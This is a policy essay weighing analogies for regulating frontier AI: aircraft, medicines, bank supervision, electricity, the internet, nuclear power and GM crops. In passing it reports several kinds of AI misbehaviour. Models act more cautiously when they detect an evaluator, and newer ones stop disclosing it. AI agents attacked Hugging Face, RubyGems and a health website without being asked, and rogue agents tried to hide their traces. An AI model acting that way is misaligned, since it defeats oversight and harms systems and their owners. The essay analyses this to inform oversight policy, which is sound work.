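Aircraft and medicines are precedents for how a government treats companies that want to sell something both useful and dangerous, whereas nuclear agreements bind states. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei calls cars, airplanes and drugs the best analogy "at least at the current stage of the exponential", where "the exponential" means AI's accelerating rise in ability.

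Amodei moved beyond supporting disclosure alone after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proved able to threaten banks and critical infrastructure through their software. He may later prefer the comparison with nuclear material, partly because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. Revising the analogy as models change makes sense, but Amodei doesn't name a measurement that would mark the move from one stage to the next.

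For now Amodei wants outside tests for the four dangers of cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under the more detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay, a government agency could fine a developer, bar it from deploying further models until it corrected a violation, and in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court first, or rely on outside evaluators' findings instead of its own view of the risk. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei names as his model, can ground an airliner on its own judgment. OpenAI's rival proposal, published eight days earlier, is weaker still because its evaluator could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out.

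Amodei's comparisons with cars, airliners and medicines do not all support the same rule. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the government checks some of them later and can order recalls. Airliners and new medicines need approval first. All three have the features on which Amodei bases the comparison, so those features may justify regulation, but they cannot explain why only some products need approval before release.

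### How an airliner gets its certificate

A manufacturer with a new design first agrees with the FAA on a list of safety requirements, called the certification basis, and on a way to demonstrate each one. The manufacturer then carries out most of the tests, such as loading the wings and flying in extreme conditions, and the FAA verifies the results. A design passes when it meets every requirement. The approval process starts well before the aircraft carries passengers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that a new aircraft needs an experimental certificate even for a test flight, and may fly only in areas that the manufacturer has reported to the FAA. A separate certificate covers the manufacture of copies.

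The toughest requirements are numerical. A failure that would destroy an airliner must happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could fly a prototype long enough to check this, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If a system fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup fails equally often, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

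After certification, airlines report faults and investigators study crashes and near misses. The FAA can also ground an aircraft model, as it did with the Boeing 737-9 in January 2024 after a panel blew out of one in flight.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a process for frontier models similar to the FAA's system, which it credits with keeping deaths in American commercial aviation to two since 2010, despite more than ten million flights a year. That count predates the January 2025 collision of an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington, which killed 67 people. Air traffic control, pilot training and accident investigation also contributed to the record, so it is good evidence for the whole system but weaker evidence for certification alone.

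### How a medicine reaches patients

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common drug after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had 60 days to object. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required proof that a drug works.

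Today a company first studies a compound's toxicity in the laboratory, then tests it on people in successively larger trials, the last of which may involve thousands of patients. The company pays for the trials and runs them under FDA oversight. FDA staff then take 6 to 10 months to examine the data and decide whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular condition, so a cancer treatment can be approved with side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill.

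Even a large drug trial misses rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a given side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 (the upper limit, with 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of patients). Doctors and companies therefore keep reporting side effects after approval. The same arithmetic applies to AI, but with many more users. If a model behaves well in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, it could still misbehave in 3 out of every 10,000, or 300,000 times in a billion conversations.

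Approval is also slow. Amodei says a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European system. The FDA's final review takes less than one of those years, so trials take up most of the time. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that reforms that sped up the FDA's reviews from 1992 had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by bringing drugs to patients sooner. Their most pessimistic estimate of the harm from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe was 56,000 years of life. These figures are a strong argument for reviewing drugs quickly, but they are little evidence on whether to abolish approval, because the faster reviews still relied on the trials.

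Requiring approval would delay AI models less than it delays drugs. Drug trials are slow largely because researchers must recruit patients and wait to see how the drug affects them, whereas testers can put thousands of questions to an AI model in a day. But even a much shorter delay could matter more for AI, because a model may be out of date within months. Amodei treats the FDA as a warning as well as an example to follow. He wants it to speed up approval of drugs discovered with AI, and to accept computer simulations in place of some trials once the simulations are reliable.

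### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every item itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known failure of this arrangement. The aircraft's large engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software to push it back down. The software relied on a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software more powerful and allowed it to act at low speeds, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about these changes. The pilots' manual did not mention the software.

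False readings from the sensor caused the software to crash two airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault within seconds. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency.

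The approval of the 737 MAX is a warning for any AI regime that relies on developers for evidence. A regulator can have a precise standard and decades of accident data and still approve a dangerous product if the people who know about a late change have a reason not to report it. Amodei's proposal avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by using outside testers. Anthropic acknowledges another conflict, "evaluator shopping", in which companies hire the most lenient tester, and suggests that the government could rate testers and assign the best ones at random. Neither measure would guarantee that testers learned of a change the developer had not mentioned.

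### Which conditions frontier models meet

Aircraft and medicines suggest that approval is effective when inspectors can measure failure, the product has a defined use, it stays the same after testing, and past accidents show inspectors what to look for.

| Condition | Airliner | Medicine | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable failure | Engineers calculate failure rates from the parts | Trials count recoveries, side effects and deaths | Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but cannot reliably show that it lacks one |
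| Stable product | Major changes need new approval | The molecule stays the same | Developers update it and users connect it to new tools |
| Defined use | Flight within set limits | A stated condition and dose | Almost any task |
| Record of harm | Decades of crashes and near misses | Decades of reported side effects | A few years of incidents, few of them serious |

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell conclude that a simple version of approval regulation would suit frontier models badly. The regulated product is hard to define, many different parties help to build and deploy it, and the harms are deeply uncertain and may spread beyond its users. But they do not rule approval out, and think that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

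*Certified Safe* is more optimistic. It points out that developers already work in stages at which a regulator could step in, and that few models are powerful enough to need review. It proposes that the regulator authorise a large training run before it starts and agree on the tests during the run. However, it cites Carpenter and Ezell on the difficulty of listing every requirement that a safe model must meet. Amodei describes the same problem at Anthropic. He says a rigid list of safety requirements could easily use up 95% of the effort on things that turn out to matter very little, while leaving out some of the biggest risks.

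The comparison is weakest on measurement. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a clinical trial's endpoint or a standard of airworthiness. The US government acted without an agreed standard in June 2026, when it issued an export-control order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch (The Next Web, *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models, and the company complied by switching the models off for everyone.

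The government's concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the government's letter "did not provide specific details". It also argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but researchers regularly find new jailbreaks for leading models, so almost every model would fail a rule that allowed none. The two sides then began to discuss a common method for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Aircraft regulators would have settled on such a method before the first test.

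Unlike aircraft and medicines, AI models may recognise that they are being tested. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the user. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, so they do not make testing useless. More worryingly, older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to detect recognition that the model does not mention.

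Changes after release are a smaller obstacle because medical regulators already have a method for handling them. When a company submits a medical device that uses AI, it can include a plan for the changes it expects to make. The FDA approves the plan along with the device, and the company needs a new review only if it goes beyond the plan. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) considers this the standout feature of the FDA's approach to AI, but adds that the agency monitors devices less well after approval than before it. The method would work for routine updates to a frontier model but would be less useful for abilities that nobody expected.

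Frontier models do not have a defined use, but a regulator need not test every use. It could test whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, which is a much narrower question than whether the model is safe. Doctors often prescribe drugs for conditions that the FDA never considered, so approval can be worthwhile even when it does not cover every use of a product.

The five questions from the theory of analogy therefore support a narrower conclusion than "regulate AI like aircraft". A regulator could reasonably require tests for the four dangers and block a model that clearly fails one. This is effective when a test reveals the danger, which is partly true for frontier models, because a successful attack in a test is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. Since a model might hide its abilities, passing would not show that it is as safe as a certified airliner, though blocking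 a model that clearly fails would still be reasonable. Cars, the main rival analogy, suggest that self-certification and recalls can be enough, but a recall cannot retrieve a model whose files are public or undo an epidemic.

### Who does the inspecting

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, including those for civil aircraft, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. It rates each on how uncertain and severe the risks are, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies did more of the auditing where these ratings were high. In aviation, officials help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it, while for radio devices they only supervise the private auditors who collect and judge the evidence.

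On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take part directly in the most sensitive AI tests, such as those that require access to a model's internal workings, and leave more routine audits to private firms. They did not measure whether any of the regimes was effective, so the study shows what governments usually do when a technology is dangerous and hard to check, but not whether it works. Even in aviation, their clearest example of heavy public involvement, Boeing employees approved their own company's work.

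Stein and colleagues also estimate that the FAA has about 29 people working on certification and inspection for every $1 billion of industry revenue, and that the FDA has between 6 and 7 for medical devices. American generative AI had revenues of about $25 billion in 2024, which would imply about 720 staff at the FAA's rate and 160 at the FDA's. These figures are rough, since the researchers often had to guess how agencies divide their staff between tasks, and revenue is a poor guide to danger. Even so, an AI regulator modelled on the FAA would clearly need more than a handful of officials.

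### Supervisors inside the bank

An inspection just before release comes too late for some dangers. An unfinished airliner in a hangar threatens almost nobody, but a developer can use a model internally long before releasing it. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has a stake in this argument because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the incident supports the argument.

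In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay calling for slower development, Amodei (2026) proposes that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He cites banking as a precedent, because some bank supervisors work alongside the staff of the banks they oversee.

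*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* describes how bank supervision works. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important bank holding companies. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and supervisors can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. Supervisors mainly judge whether a bank manages its risks well, and look at the underlying data when something seems wrong. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations staff in banks permanently, while British regulators tend not to.

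Governments supervise banks closely because a bank can go from healthy to ruined between two annual inspections, and its failure harms people who never dealt with it. Both reasons apply to frontier AI. The cost would also be manageable, since *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* counts only three to six American companies at the frontier. The comparison is weaker on measurement, because bank supervisors have agreed ways to estimate possible losses and AI evaluators have no equivalent. The essay argues that this makes flexible supervision more suitable than fixed rules. That is plausible, but flexible supervision relies more on the supervisors' judgment, which makes their independence more important.

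A more serious difference is legal power. Bank supervisors work for the state and can penalise a bank that refuses to cooperate. Embedded evaluators are private organisations invited in by a company, which can ask them to leave unless a law prevents it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes reducing this weakness through contracts that protect access in advance, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and agreed steps for raising urgent concerns. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged. Six companies have also agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

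Regulators who work closely with companies risk regulatory capture, in which they come to serve the companies they oversee. Supervisors may go easy on a bank because they hope for a well-paid job there, or because they have come to share the views of the people they work with. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, calls embedding AI auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes auditors who get a desk and a badge, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise their friends. Yet he also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and keeping auditors at a distance would limit that access.

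To keep supervisors independent, bank regulators move them to a different bank at least every five years, make them wait before taking a job with a bank they supervised, and have different teams examine the same question across several banks. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, adds that evaluators should have no other significant business with AI companies and should keep full editorial control. Independence from the companies does not satisfy everyone. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe.

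Even supervisors who are not captured may fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time. An embedded evaluator with no power to block anything would be in a weaker position than those supervisors. The banking precedent therefore supports embedding evaluators as a way to gather information, but as a safeguard only if someone with authority must respond to their findings.

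### Whether approval protects the largest developers

Large companies sometimes welcome regulation because their smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Amodei's June proposal would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules "to lock in its own dominance". Regulation does favor large companies in medicine, where trials cost so much that small firms often sell promising drugs to large ones. *Certified Safe* concedes that approval could be too burdensome for small AI firms and new entrants, and considers subsidies.

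Anthropic responds to the concern that testing costs would keep start-ups out of the market by proposing to exempt smaller developers. Its proposed duties apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, $20 million of testing would add 2%, which is unlikely to keep it out of the market.

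Delays in approval could protect the leading companies more than fees do, because established developers can keep selling their existing models while a challenger waits. Approval could also be much harder to get for developers that publish their models' files for anyone to download, since they cannot restrict a model after release. Some of these developers are Anthropic's most important competitors on price. The thresholds do not address the delays or the difficulty of approving downloadable models.

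A company's self-interest still doesn't make its argument wrong. American aviation leaders campaigned for the 1926 federal law that first required the government to certify aircraft and license pilots, because they thought the industry could not grow while the public was afraid to fly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that one prominent failure can damage a whole industry's reputation, so safe companies have a reason to want rules for careless ones. But the objection is a good reason not to let the largest developers write the tests or set the thresholds. It is also a reason to give testers a deadline. Congress gave the FDA 180 days, which would be far too long for AI.

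## Electricity, the internet and nuclear power as arguments against early rules

Opponents of early AI rules point to electricity and the internet, which spread through the economy under few rules at first, and to the later laws that dealt with much of the damage. They also argue that caution kept nuclear power and genetically modified crops small or expensive, even though these technologies were useful. These comparisons assume that waiting is safe, which is true only if a technology's early harms are small enough to survive and visible enough for someone to correct.

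### Electricity and slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor developed the comparison with electricity most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it does not mean mundane or predictable either.

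Their argument separates the invention of a method from its use. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with an example from legal practice. Creating a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen, and diffusion can take decades.

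Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the gains in productivity took nearly 40 years to appear. Factory owners who only electrified their old factories gained little. To benefit more, they had to redesign the building around a production line and hire, train and supervise workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar obstacles. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Dangerous uses spread even more slowly. Self-driving cars, for example, took over two decades to develop because companies could not safely expand their road tests any faster.

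If diffusion is slow, regulators have time to watch AI in use and correct problems. The essay therefore recommends control at the point of use. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot determine whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, so the better defences are spam filters, secure browsers and staff training. The essay also recommends building resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, through early-warning systems, research on risks, protection for whistleblowers and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems.

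Narayanan and Kapoor reject attempts to limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences to build models or bans on publishing model files, which they call nonproliferation. They think such limits would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that limits would leave many applications dependent on a few models, so that one flaw could affect them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They concede that one of their own recommendations, releasing models openly to promote competition, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

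Narayanan and Kapoor accept disclosure and oppose licensing, so their conclusion is narrower than "do not regulate AI". Existing practice also supports their position. Selbst and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, note that regulators had applied sector rules to predictive software in hiring, credit and housing for years before ChatGPT.

### The electric motor

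Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found Google's deep-learning research team, calls AI "the new electricity". In 2024, while opposing a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, he compared a model to an electric motor. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will use it in a bomb. Ng concluded that governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the models themselves.

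In Brewer's terms, the analogy-warranting rule is that whoever decides what a general component is used for is responsible for its safety. The rationale is that only this person knows enough to prevent the harm. Both the rule and the rationale apply to the fraudulent email.

These analogies hold less well when the component supplies most of the danger. Someone with a motor still needs explosives, a guidance system and engineering skill to make a guided bomb. A sufficiently capable AI model might supply the skill needed to make a biological weapon, which is often the hardest part to obtain. Governments restrict who may buy explosives even though miners and demolition crews use them, so a component can be controlled even if it has many uses.

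A motor also does nothing until someone installs it, but AI agents can act while their developer is testing them. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents were taking one of the company's own tests, and no customer had misused a product. A rule limited to uses of AI would have applied only if it counted a developer's own tests as a use.

Control at the point of use can also be strict. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the light-touch regulation of self-driving cars, in which the threat of losing a licence restrained companies. But California requires a permit before companies can put driverless cars on public roads, and it suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. That is approval regulation, run by the kind of office that Sacks cites as an example of delay. The motor comparison therefore concerns where a rule should apply and leaves open whether the rule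 should come before or after the harm.

### How the argument changed in 2026

Thompson (2026) made the strongest objection to the electricity comparison in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted that AI would change the labour market slowly. But he thought "extraordinary" rules that keep some products off the market were justified, because new models acquire dangerous abilities that even their developers do not foresee.

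In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. Their case against restriction depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed people for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders benefited because they have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Openly available models are only months behind the best ones, so restriction would delay attackers by a few months at most. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend money on protecting schools, hospitals and power grids.

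Kapoor and Narayanan changed their position further after the agent incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at cyberattack. They now want developers to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies run themselves.

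They also think much of their view has held up, including the "continuity hypothesis" that warning signs will appear before serious harm. The public learned about rogue agents, and reacted fiercely, while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing great damage.

That supports the hypothesis, but the sample is biased. An agent that hid its traces well would not be among the known incidents, so the known agents were bound to look clumsy. How much this matters depends on how closely companies monitor their systems.

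Progress in AI research has been rapid. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but institutions to determine how fast society changes. They plan to repeat their first tests of open-ended research with better models, after expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

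Narayanan and Kapoor designed their claim about diffusion to hold however quickly methods improve, so fast research does not refute it. The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* instead accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the rival view, that superintelligence would transform the world soon after it arrived, whereas electricity took decades. Electricity changed factories slowly because people had to redesign them. That history cannot settle the dispute, which is over whether AI will do much of the redesigning.

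Narayanan said he would revise his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, according to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. In May 2026 he and four colleagues criticised Google for exaggerating how independently its agents had written an operating system. But they also saw growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods almost unaided. This ability is narrower than a general assistant's, but it is a step towards one.

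### The internet policy of 1997

In *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, published in July 1997, the Clinton administration declared that the private sector should lead and that any necessary laws should be "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple". The administration opposed customs duties and special taxes on internet trade, and it asked companies to protect their customers' privacy through self-regulation. Congress had already passed a law in 1996 that shielded websites from most liability for what their users posted.

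Admirers of the United States' light-touch internet policy credit it with the success of companies such as Amazon and Google. Europe had stricter privacy law from 1995 and produced no internet company of comparable size. The comparison gives their view some support, but the United States also had more venture capital, a huge market with one main language, and a network that grew out of government-funded research. Europe also gave websites some protection from liability in 2000. China built enormous internet companies under heavy state control, so a large internet industry can develop without a light touch.

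Some internet rules helped the industry grow. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2000 law that made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions. Overall, the US Congress passed internet rules that companies could easily predict and follow.

The fight over encryption is stronger evidence against early restriction, because the government tried it and later abandoned much of it. In the 1990s it restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action later removed many of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. In Kapoor and Narayanan's account, officials were so worried about criminals that they nearly held back a technology that protects everyone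 else.

The lesson applies only partly to AI. Encryption mostly protects its users, while a model that finds software flaws can be used equally well to repair a system or break into it. Kapoor and Narayanan also note that the invention of dynamite led to terrorism and to wider police surveillance, which societies accepted.

Critics of the 1997 policy point to privacy, where people could see the problem but rules did not follow. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission reported that self-regulation had fallen short and asked Congress for a law. Twenty-five years later Congress had still not passed a general privacy law. By then large companies depended on collecting personal data and had the money and motive to resist one. Critics often cite social media as another such case.

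Other harms of the early internet were easier to correct. In 2000 a 15-year-old in Canada knocked several leading websites offline, but they were soon working again. Worms did billions of dollars of damage and led to better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Society could learn from such attacks as they happened because it recovered from each one.

### Why reactors became expensive

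Opponents of early AI rules often cite nuclear power as a technology that caution ruined. Part of their case is strong. Our World in Data, a research publication, combines several studies to estimate deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
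| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure includes deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. It includes fewer than 500 from Chernobyl. Using the World Health Organization's estimate of up to 4,000 would roughly double the nuclear figure, but coal would still be hundreds of times deadlier. Replacing reactors with coal plants therefore leads to more deaths. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's decision to close its reactors was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal plants replaced some of the power.

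These figures describe reactors that operated under strict rules, so they cannot show how safe reactors would have been without those rules. The Chernobyl reactor lacked the full containment building that was standard in the West. But the death rates show that a society can regulate one danger so heavily that it ends up with a worse one.

It is less clear whether regulation made reactors expensive. In a 2016 study, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Before interest and after adjusting for inflation, the cost of American reactors begun around 1967 was roughly $600 to $900 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $1,800 to $2,500 for those begun five years later. Some that were still unfinished in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, cost several times more than that. In South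 Korea, costs fell over the decades.

New safety rules clearly contributed to the rising cost of building American nuclear plants, because regulators changed requirements during construction and builders had to tear out finished work. But a 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that "soft" costs such as engineering work and supervision caused over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that. Utilities also cancelled many orders in the 1970s because demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. High interest rates made each month of delay more expensive.

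South Korea regulated its reactors too, but the same companies built similar designs repeatedly. The comparison suggests that unstable rules and one-off designs did more damage than safety rules themselves. AI developers are less exposed to rules changing mid-project than utilities were, since a training run takes months and a reactor can take a decade. A requirement that changed halfway through a training run could still waste a great deal of money, which is a reason to settle the tests before the run begins.

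### The opposite lesson from nuclear power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for accidents with civilian AI. Countries raced to build weapons but did not race to run unsafe power stations, because a country that neglected safety would suffer most of the damage itself. They add that fear of accidents produced a backlash that held the technology back in many countries.

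The history of nuclear power can be used to argue for early rules as easily as against them. Three Mile Island caused no detectable deaths, yet it hardened public opposition to nuclear power and led to years of new requirements. Someone who wants AI to spread widely therefore has a reason to support early rules that could prevent its first serious accident.

In the October 2026 article *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj describes the largest AI companies as hostages of one another, since one reckless company can discredit the rest, and cites the nuclear industry as one that managed to regulate itself. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations within a year of the Three Mile Island accident. Its inspectors, many on loan from other plants, grade each plant and report the results to company heads. American reactors produced less than 60%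 of their potential output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s, although mergers and competition probably contributed to the increase.

Two differences weaken this precedent for AI. Utilities mostly had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by sharing safety methods, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers. Nuclear power also had a government regulator that could close plants, and industry inspection worked best with that backing. The institute had complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect, before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

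### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified crops are a clearer case of excessive caution. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and almost the only one its farmers have grown since is a single type of maize. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that eating approved modified crops was riskier than eating conventional ones. In a 2014 analysis of 147 studies, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that the crops had raised yields by 22% on average and cut chemical pesticide use by 37%.

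Golden Rice, which scientists modified to supply vitamin A to children who lack it, is the best-known crop to have been delayed. Its developers announced it in 2000, the Philippines approved it for farming only in 2021, and a court there stopped its cultivation in 2024. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life to a decade of delay. Opposition caused only part of the delay. The first version also contained too little of the nutrient, and breeders struggled to produce local varieties with good yields.

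American regulators treated genetically engineered crops much as Ng would treat AI. From 1986 they regulated the products of genetic engineering under existing laws rather than creating a separate set of rules for the technique. Companies still needed official permission for field trials, and they normally consulted the FDA before selling food from a new crop.

European caution did the most harm after evidence became available. In the 1990s nobody had decades of data on genetically modified food, but regulators could run tests, and farmers elsewhere were growing the crops on a vast scale. This history therefore gives limited support to the claim that governments should never act early, and much stronger support to giving precautionary rules an expiry date, so that their defenders have to justify them again with new evidence.

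### AI fears and the Covid response

Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, compares the fear of AI with the reaction to the pandemic. The subtitle describes rushed regulation as bad regulation. Most of his argument restates the case for control at the point of use. He thinks that "there is no 'one' AI", only a tool with separate applications in medicine, commerce, defence and other sectors, and that existing laws can cover each application with some changes. He notes that President Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, had reached similar positions within a week.

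The pandemic killed millions of people, so it is an awkward precedent for calling a fear exaggerated. It better supports the claim that emergency measures can outlast their justification. Some American school districts kept most pupils at home for over a year, and many children fell behind.

Delay also caused harm. In 2025 the British public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic cited modelling suggesting that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. Infections were doubling every few days, so a government that waited for clear proof of harm would act too late.

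Covid lockdowns restricted nearly everyone, while the disputed rules for frontier models would directly restrict a few companies, although their customers might have to wait for new products. Governments rushed in 2020 partly because they had prepared badly, so the fear of panicked regulation is also a reason to write careful rules before an emergency.

### Whether rules could follow the harm

The third of the five questions, whether advanced AI has the feature that made waiting tolerable in the source case, matters most for these comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor give a good example of a rule that succeeded even though it came after the harm. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, in which automated trading played a part, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within an hour. Exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices, and five weeks later the financial regulator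 approved new circuit breakers to pause trading in a share whose price moved too sharply. Waiting was tolerable because everyone had seen the crash, the damage was largely reversible, and a regulator already had the authority to act.

AI harms may be harder to see than those of electricity. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, in May 2026, and an AI agent breached an Australian government health website in June. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, both incidents came to light only after the Hugging Face attack, and even the European Union's reporting duty has gaps that could leave similar incidents unreported. Regulators cannot respond to harms that nobody outside the company knows about. This is an argument for early disclosure rules, which supporters of the electricity comparison already accept.

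Some harms are easier to reverse than others. An employer can withdraw a biased hiring program and reconsider the applicants, and most companies recover from a cyberattack. But no one can recall an engineered virus after its release, and a major epidemic could occur without smaller ones first that give legislators time to learn. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker must still obtain materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can tighten control over those steps now, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Such controls would help against any attacker, with or without AI, but they are themselves a precaution and protect people only if governments adopt them before the first attack.

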